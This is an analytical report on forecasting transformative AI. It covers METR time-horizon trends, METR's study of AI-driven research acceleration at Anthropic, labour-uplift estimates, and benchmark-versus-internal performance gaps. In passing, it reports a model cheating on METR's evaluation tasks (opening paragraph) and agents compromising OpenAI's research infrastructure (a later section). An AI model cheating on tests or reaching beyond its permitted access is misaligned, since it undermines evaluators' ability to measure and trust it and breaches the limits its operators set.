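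Cheating is a newer problem. According to Metavert, METR tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The highest is at least four and a half doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule alone could change ΔT by 16 months.

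## The case for about a year: when AI speeds up AI research

The waits calculated from METR's trend all assume that the doubling time stays at its present value. That may be wrong if AI helps build the next AI. A measured doubling time reflects how much AI helped researchers on average during the measurement period. If better models help more, future doublings will take less time than past ones, and dividing the remaining distance by the old speed will give too late a date.

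The forecaster should count this help only once, though. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months already includes everything AI has contributed so far, so learning that AI has doubled the speed of research is no reason to halve it. The doubling time would shorten only if AI's help increased further.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives a separate reason to expect shorter doublings. An AI that can plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for tasks lasting several weeks should be able to use the same skills on tasks lasting several months. The time horizon would then grow faster even if research didn't speed up.

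### Adding up doublings that keep getting shorter

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months, and each later one takes less time than the one before by a fixed proportion *s*. The total time for all of them is a geometric series:

*d* + *d*(1 − *s*) + *d*(1 − *s*)² + … = *d* ÷ *s*

If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.6 ÷ 0.10, or 36 months. Starting from November 2026, they would all fit in before the end of 2029. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, the total is 24 months, and they would fit in before the end of 2028.

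A finish line that is *n* doublings away takes only part of that time:

ΔT = *d* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ) ÷ *s*

The table applies this to a time horizon that starts at 40 hours:

| Each doubling is shorter by | One-year tasks | Three-year tasks | A million times the present horizon | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 months | 26 months | 72 months | no limit |
| 4% | 19 months | 23 months | 50 months | 90 months |
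| 10% | 16 months | 19 months | 32 months | 36 months |
| 15% | 14 months | 17 months | 23 months | 24 months |

If transformative AI means AI that can do one-year tasks, a lot of acceleration brings it only six months sooner than none, because fewer than six doublings remain for acceleration to shorten. If the threshold is very high, the difference is several years. Acceleration therefore matters most to people who think transformative AI requires capabilities far beyond today's.

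The pattern has to break before the limit, so nothing real becomes infinite. At 10%, the 21st doubling would take 13 days and the 51st about 14 hours, and nobody can design, train and test a better AI in 14 hours. But for as long as the pattern holds, setting a higher threshold for transformative AI can't push the date past the limit.

Time horizons are a slightly special case, because an infinite horizon would just mean that an AI's chance of success no longer depends on the length of the task. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, think it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate coding. If none is, the trend can give a date for automated coding only if the doubling time shrinks, because a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite.

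(Doublings that get shorter don't always have a limit. If the second took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total would grow forever. Shortening every doubling by at least some fixed proportion is enough to guarantee a limit.)

METR's own figures suggest that each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last, rather than 10% less. The doubling time was 4.7 months for models from 2024 and 3.6 months for recent ones, and about seven doublings of roughly four months each separate the two groups. This estimate is very rough, and it doesn't show what caused the acceleration. Finding out whether AI is speeding up research required evidence from inside an AI company.

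### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied research at Anthropic. They had access to internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports their findings.

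The main measurement was the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Ifeng's *Former OpenAI Researcher Changes Position* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the two years before.

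The interval doesn't cover every way of analysing the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggested two possible reasons for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

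METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. One researcher said that coding an idea and getting the experiment running used to take a day or two, and that with AI it was worth trying more ideas. Others gave AI agents ten ideas at once to build and test. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" there.

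Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company's reason was that this information could speed up its competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

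The 1.9 therefore deserves more trust than the 80%, because METR published the curve behind it and other people can argue about how to fit it. The 80% is a guess based on mostly secret evidence. Anthropic does at least seem unlikely to have been exaggerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, whereas Anthropic had leaned towards thinking they had not.

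The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

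If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' effective work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this multiplier, the labour uplift, at about ten. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the secret evidence. The estimate has three steps.

AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because companies use more computation for training. If training computation grows no faster than before, the rate of algorithmic progress must more than double for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra estimates that it must increase by a factor of 2 to 3.

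Next, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = √(labour × experiment computing)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the output requires nine times the labour. A factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms therefore requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

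The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers discover the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. In the past, hiring and growth in computing kept progress steady despite this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, while hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. Cotra thinks the uplift may have to be about ten after several months at that speed. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve.

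A tenfold uplift speeds up research more than hiring ten times as many people would, because people have to coordinate and wait for one another. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The first two steps are easy to redo with Epoch AI's measured growth rates. Training computation contributes 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms 0.48, for a total of 1.03. Doubling the total to 2.07 while computation stays at 0.56 leaves 1.51 for algorithms, which is 3.2 times their old rate. The square of 3.2 is about 10, even before ideas get any harder to find. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

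| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 |
| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 6 |
| 2 times | 3.2 times | 10 |
| 3 times | 5.3 times | 28 |

METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3, so the uplift could be anywhere from 3 to 28. The calculation also assumes that each additional point on Anthropic's index represents the same multiplication of effective compute, which is convenient but hard to verify.

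Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, got a lower figure from different evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that the uplift would be √8, or about 2.8, if coding had taken up half of their time and AI didn't help with the other half. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, because some of the extra code is padding or barely useful.

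Kwa also thought that an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the speed of research, using weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing. This conflicts with Cotra's figure less than it seems, because Kwa's formula has no separate term for the growth of training computation. If an uplift of 3.5 doubles only algorithmic progress, overall progress rises by slightly less than half.

The twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff is weaker support than its closeness to ten suggests, because it is based on their own sense of their speed and not on a measurement. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had little experience with AI, so the error is probably smaller at Anthropic.

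### How compounding gets to a year

Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds. A better AI speeds up researchers more, so they produce the next AI sooner, and that AI speeds them up even more. She says the naive extrapolation from this is superintelligence within a year.

A crude schedule shows how that might work. Suppose that Anthropic's last two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, doubled its pace, and that every further two years' worth doubles it again. At the present doubled pace, the next two years' worth takes 12 months. The following ones take 6 months, 3 months, and so on:

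12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

This is the same series as before, with each period 50% shorter than the last. But the first 12 months bring only two years' worth of progress, and most of the progress comes in the second year. Superintelligence within a year would require either stronger feedback than this or a starting point already quite close to superintelligence.

The compounding is also an inference. METR fitted Anthropic's scores with one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after. The steeper line means that progress became faster, not that it is still accelerating. Cotra expects further acceleration because AI's share of the speed-up seems to have grown during the year, as other causes faded. The evidence for this is among the material Anthropic removed.

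### The extrapolations of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (METR's ratio of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7.) In *AI 2027*, a scenario that group members published in April 2025, AI research reaches this speed in about April 2027, so on METR's figures the real world is about five months ahead of the scenario.

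Their milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. It is narrower than transformative AI, because an AI could reach it without being able to do most other jobs.

| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Does it include further acceleration from automation? |
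|---|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 | No |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 | No |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | No |
| Extra uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 | Only in the uplift per point |
| Davidson's simple model of a feedback loop | some time in 2027 | Yes |
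| The group's full model, filtered to match METR's result | February 2027 | Yes |

Research judgement, or "research taste", means choosing promising directions, designing experiments and interpreting their results. The first method estimates how good AI already is at this and extends its improvement in a straight line until AI matches a top human team. The date is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. Getting a 2027 date this way requires no feedback, only that the recent, faster pace continues.

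The uplift method gives the latest date. In August, the group introduced a version for coding that extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one. An uplift of one means that AI gives no help, so subtracting one leaves only the help. For example, a survey at Anthropic found a median self-reported uplift of 4 in March, and staff now report about 12. If the two figures are comparable, uplift minus one rose from 3 to 11, nearly two doublings in about eight months. Lifland and colleagues think that a plain exponential may be too cautious for this quantity, but that the staff's reports may be too optimistic.

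The third method uses data from Anthropic. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd similarly extrapolated that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast depends heavily on what "leads" means, and on whether the last few tasks are as easy to automate as the first quarter of them were.

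The fourth method starts from the observation that each additional point on the capability index seems to increase uplift by more than the last. Lifland and colleagues extend that increase in a straight line. They get December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI did no meaningful research work a year ago. The July date is earlier because the same help would then have taken less time to appear.

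In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but this assumes that better algorithms can make progress accelerate without more computing power, which is the main point in dispute.

The February date is the hardest to take literally. Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Even in the most aggressive version of the model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. When an outcome this unlikely under a model occurs, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match may match for the wrong reasons. The dates also move later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because that usually means slower growth after May.

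Given these results, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The six methods aren't independent, so their similar dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Most depend on data from one company, Anthropic, and several on the same twelve months. If something other than AI caused the change there, most of the dates would shift together.

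### Other explanations for the jump

The blogger Nostalgebraist has proposed such a cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). In 2024, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when the company started training them to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that the same improvement in training may just have reached Anthropic later. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 weren't good enough. The industry as a whole hasn't sped up twice either, since each company sped up once.

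This explanation predicts the observed pattern of a sudden change followed by a straight line. It would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since some of those developers had sped up before October 2025, which would have raised the earlier rate. METR accepts that non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025, but disagrees with Nostalgebraist about what has sustained the pace since. That part of METR's case is largely secret.

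A new model family may account for some of the change as well. Judging by public models alone, scores may have jumped once with Claude Mythos, a larger model than its predecessors, and otherwise risen at their old rate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep, which is still a substantial acceleration but smaller than 1.9.

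The choice of index matters too. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which an AI works through many steps by itself, while mathematics drives more of the recent growth in Epoch AI's index. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding matters more for automating AI research. But a program can check the answers on these coding and agentic tasks, and METR warns that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

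Google DeepMind's experience seemed to contradict Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). DeepMind's capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

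Within two months, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account. In an interview by Stephen Morris (2026), *DeepMind: Our AI Models Develop Themselves*, published on 29 November, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. Perhaps much changed in those weeks, but the October report was based on data, while the interview gave an executive's opinion. DeepMind's figures remain the best public evidence that a leading company can automate most of its coding without progress getting noticeably faster.

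### Whether the acceleration can continue

Even if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, progress could still settle at about twice the old rate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he believed before the report, because two years' worth of progress seems to have produced a surprising amount of extra labour. He has changed his mind only slightly about the second stage and a bit more about the third.

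Computing power for experiments could limit the second stage, because ten times as many ideas are of little use to a lab with no spare chips to test them on. At the extreme, extra labour would barely help unless computing also grew faster, but METR's result counts against this. Davidson finds a moderate version more plausible, in which limited computing caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. A doubling of speed is too small to test that cap. Some algorithms may also become worthwhile only in larger training runs, so researchers couldn't find them early however fast they worked. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but wasn't confident, and Anthropic removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

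A cap of this kind would do more to prevent an explosion than to delay the nearer milestones. If each doubling of the time horizon is 10% shorter than the last, progress takes more than ten doublings to reach three times its present speed. Three-year tasks are about seven doublings away, so a cap at three times the present speed wouldn't change their date. It would delay even a millionfold increase in the horizon by only about four months.

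The difficulty of finding new ideas is a more serious threat to compounding. With Cotra's formula and a fixed amount of experiment computing, doubling the labour multiplies research output by √2, or 1.41. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the research labour that AI supplies. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

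| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|
| 1.27 times | 10% shorter |
| 1.41 times | unchanged |
| 2 times | 41% longer |

In the last row, AI still helps enormously with its own development, but progress slows anyway. The threshold moves if AI labour grows faster than capability. If each doubling of capability quadruples the labour, ideas can get twice as hard to find each time before progress stops accelerating. Davidson's stronger view of the first stage therefore matters for whether an explosion happens, as well as for when full automation arrives. He is still unsure whether an explosion will happen.

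Growth in computing power would also help. Kwa notes that Anthropic's is tripling every year, which by his weights raises the research input about 1.6-fold a year even if labour doesn't change. Progress could therefore stay fast as long as companies can keep buying chips at this rate, even if AI's help never compounds.

In an essay on mathematics that Patel quotes, Toby Ord argues that AI is starting to automate proof but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. If AI research also depends on asking the right questions, people would still be the bottleneck after AI automated the experiments. Anthropic gave this some support in April 2026, when it said that AI was helping mainly with engineering execution rather than research judgement.

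Patel replies that AI research needs less of that ability than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof partly for the understanding it brings, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model smarter. A system that combines known ideas and tests thousands of them could make a lot of progress without new theory. Patel points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without showing any ability to found new fields. This is a good argument that some progress doesn't require judgement, but large training runs cost much more than checking proofs, so it matters more to choose the right ones.

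People who accept METR's result still differ on how much it should change their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away, and now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. In the debate Patel hosted in November, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%.

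## Do benchmark tasks measure real research?

Most short estimates of ΔT are based on tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Research inside an AI company is messier. If AI is worse at this research, the field is further from transformative AI than METR's time horizons suggest. If AI is also improving at it more slowly, forecasters have overestimated the rate of progress too.

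By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had both published data on how AI performs on their internal work. The writer Ramez Naam found a very large gap between these data and benchmark results, although the gap adds less to ΔT than its size suggests.

### Naam's comparison

METR doesn't test every model, so Naam estimated horizons on METR's tasks for the models that the two companies were using. He based each estimate on the model's score on Epoch AI's benchmark index, known as ECI. He then compared these horizons with the length of internal task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time.

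Naam found that the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the internal ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also compared the internal horizons with the *AI 2027* scenario and with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September:

| Compared with the internal 80% horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon estimated from the same models' ECI scores | 33 times | 41 times |
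| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Leading models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The first row is the most trustworthy. On METR's recent trend, Claude Mythos's 80% horizon of about three hours in May would have grown to just under seven hours by September. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, which fits that trend well, while an estimate of 26.7 hours is about four times what the trend predicts.

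Errors in METR's task lengths probably can't explain a 33-fold gap either. Adjusting for the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis would still leave about a 14-fold gap. In the same reanalysis, counting people's failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28 to 47%, which would slightly widen the gap.

### What the companies measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

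OpenAI also announced in that report that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a horizon of 12 minutes, because the intern works under human direction and an agent that sometimes completes a three-day task can still fail at many short ones.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up, looked at where the agents' performance was uneven. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). We can use this figure to check Naam without relying on ECI. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should complete about 90% of such tasks. A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about one-seventeenth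 of 40 hours.

So the gap is real, but it seems to be smaller at 50% success than at 80%.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) states that AI had not significantly sped up the company's research. This finding is compatible with Naam's figure of 41 but doesn't confirm it, because a company could see no overall acceleration for many reasons besides short task horizons.

### What the gap does to ΔT

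A constant gap delays every milestone by the same amount:

extra wait = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A 33-fold gap is 5.0 doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Google's 41-fold gap would add 19 months, and the 17-fold gap at 50% success would add about 15.

A slower growth rate does more damage, because it multiplies the whole wait, including the part that the gap has added. The table shows the time until AI completes 80% of one-year tasks, starting from a benchmark horizon of eight hours in November 2026:

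| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7.2 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 29 months | 57 months | 96 months |
| Constant 33-fold gap | 47 months | 94 months | 156 months |

Naam's 33-fold gap alone moves the date when AI can do one-year tasks from spring 2029 to autumn 2030. If AI's horizon on real work also doubles only once a year, the date is late 2039. People who accept the 33-fold gap can therefore still expect AI to do one-year tasks fairly soon, unless they also think progress on real work is much slower.

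Even the 18 months may be too many, because part of the gap could come from whose time is being measured. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced staff on METR's own code. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, this difference could account for all of the 17-fold gap at 50% success and much of the 33-fold gap at 80%.

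The same difference was one reason to choose one-year tasks over one-month tasks as the endpoint. Choosing the longer endpoint for that reason and then adding 15 or 18 months for Naam's gap counts the difference twice. Measured in staff time, going from a little over two hours to one working month takes about six doublings, or 22 months, compared with 20 months in the calculation from METR's horizons to one-year tasks.

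(The gap does add to the wait for anyone who thinks that transformative AI requires a year of an experienced researcher's work. It also adds to the wait if the classifier was estimating how long a newcomer would take.)

### Is AI improving more slowly at real work?

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so he thinks the gap has been widening. If it kept widening, that would be a much stronger argument for a long wait than the gap alone.

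But in four months, the horizon would have grown by only 1.1 doublings at METR's recent rate. If tasks of a given length had become as hard for AI over those months as tasks twice as long used to be, the measured horizon would hardly have changed, even if the models had kept improving at that rate.

Something like this may have happened, since researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. OpenAI reported in September that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common. Success rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If a tenth of all delegated tasks switched from the first kind to the second, the overall success rate would fall by more than five percentage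 points without any change in the agents.

The choice of tasks can affect the measured growth rate, even within METR's own collection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its task set in January. The measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%.

The period Naam studied is also a poor sample of normal research at OpenAI. In July the company temporarily shut down part of its training system after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model. These measures mainly affected training, so they may not explain much of the slow growth in the horizon.

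METR's work in other domains gives some reason to expect a constant gap between benchmark tasks and real research. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains, though their time horizons differ widely, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If research inside OpenAI is like another domain, AI will be worse at it than at the benchmark tasks but will improve at about the same rate.

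However, one finding by Nguyen and Fithian counts in Naam's favour: task length makes little difference to how well AI does on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If internal tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement in the models should have lengthened the horizon a lot, so slow growth at 12 minutes is more surprising than it would be at eight hours. The same pattern also makes the 12-minute figure very uncertain, because a small error in the success rate could move it almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes.

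The published data are therefore much stronger evidence for a gap in level than for a difference in growth rate, though Naam could still be right about both.

### Impossible tasks and real gains

One objection Naam lists to his own comparison is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, so their data would understate what the best AI can do. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores.

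The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. METR's tasks all have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there or to get a result that no method could produce. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed 80% of the time overall, agents have to complete 94% of the others, and on METR's curve that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 19% are impossible, the horizon becomes 32 times shorter, which is nearly the whole gap at OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, agents can't reach 80% on tasks of any length.

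A modest share of impossible tasks could produce a gap like Naam's, so the 80% horizon is a bad measure to use on tasks that nobody has checked. But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. With 19% of tasks impossible, agents should still have finished more than 70% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and they finished 46%. Setting aside a fifth of the tasks would reduce the gap at 50% success only from 17 to about 10, and the extra wait from 15 months to 12.

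Human help causes a similar problem. A METR task comes with full instructions, while a researcher might type a short request and expect to clarify it later. If the agent needs that clarification, it hasn't finished the task on its own, even though METR's instructions would have included the missing information.

OpenAI also reports that agents are useful. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, and were asking colleagues for technical help less often. One team stopped holding its help sessions. OpenAI cautions that the amounts of code and experiments are hard to interpret, partly because its computing power had also grown.

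These gains are consistent with short horizons, because agents can save work without succeeding 80% of the time. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task and spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the researcher saves about an hour on average. AI can therefore speed up research even if Naam's gap is real. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is further evidence of this, although METR measured it on benchmarks.

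### Tasks that need judgement

The internal data leave out some of the hardest parts of research. Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. Even if AI could complete every task researchers now give it, people might still be deciding which tasks were worth doing.

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

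Its November update added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, who work in this field, scored the designs, and Newsroom America reports that they considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models may do poorly on these tasks partly because slow or unclear feedback makes reinforcement learning harder.

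AI is improving at these tasks too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and nobody knows how many more improvements like this AI needs before it can run a research programme.

If transformative AI needs both execution and judgement, ΔT is the longer of the two waits. A 20-month estimate for execution is then only a lower bound, and a faster trend in coding doesn't bring the date closer once judgement is the bottleneck. This complicates the AI Futures Project's forecast of July or September 2027, which extrapolates research judgement directly. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

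Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A program can score thousands of attempts at a coding task overnight, but an expert has to read and judge each proposed evaluation. METR will need more of this expert review as the work becomes longer and more open-ended.

### A test that could settle it

An AI company could answer much of this by testing many models on the same real tasks. It would take a random sample of the work its researchers finished this year, including work they didn't delegate, and save the code and data as they were at the start of each task. People have already completed these tasks, so none would be impossible, and the company could time other researchers on some of them instead of estimating how long they take.

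Models from the past two years would then attempt every task without help. Researchers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge whether they would use the result. The company could measure the growth rate without waiting for new models, because the old ones already exist. The tasks would stay the same, so researchers delegating harder work couldn't distort the measured rate. The company would need to make sure the newer models hadn't seen the solutions in training.

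Repeating Naam's comparison as new data come in would be slower. If one horizon doubles every 3.6 months and another every 7.2, the ratio between them grows by a factor of less than 1.5 in four months, and a change in the tasks could easily hide a difference that small. After a year the factor is more than 3.

Choosing research directions would be harder to include, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. The company could give models only the information available at the time of a past decision, ask them which projects to pursue, and compare their choices with those of its researchers. But it would know the outcomes only for projects it ran.

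Naam wants Anthropic to publish internal data as detailed as OpenAI's. This test would also be most useful at Anthropic, because most of the evidence for a ΔT of about a year comes from there.

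## How far the answer moves when an assumption changes

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since April 2025 and explained its reasons each time. It first delayed its predicted dates by years, mostly because it had rebuilt its model. In 2026 it moved them earlier by at least as much, mostly because of new evidence about how fast AI was improving.

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

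Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a world in which AI automates coding in March 2027 and goes on to superintelligence within the year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians of two authors, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the group's later updates, they run as follows:

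| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | A different model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | A faster measured doubling time |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the author | (same range) | METR's findings at Anthropic |

The new model of December 2025 moved the date for a superhuman coder, an AI that does a top company's coding better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. With each input at Lifland's median, the old model gave January 2027 if doublings of the time horizon kept getting shorter, and September 2028 if they didn't. The new one gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the larger gap of five years:

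| Change | Later by about |
|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other revised inputs, mostly about the horizon's future growth | 0.4 years |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing for experiments counted as a separate input | 1 year |

New data on AI's abilities therefore account for about an eighth of the delay, and even that figure leaves out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. The two years in the middle row came partly from correcting a mistake. In the old model, if AI doubled researchers' output, software would improve twice as fast forever, however hard new ideas became to find.

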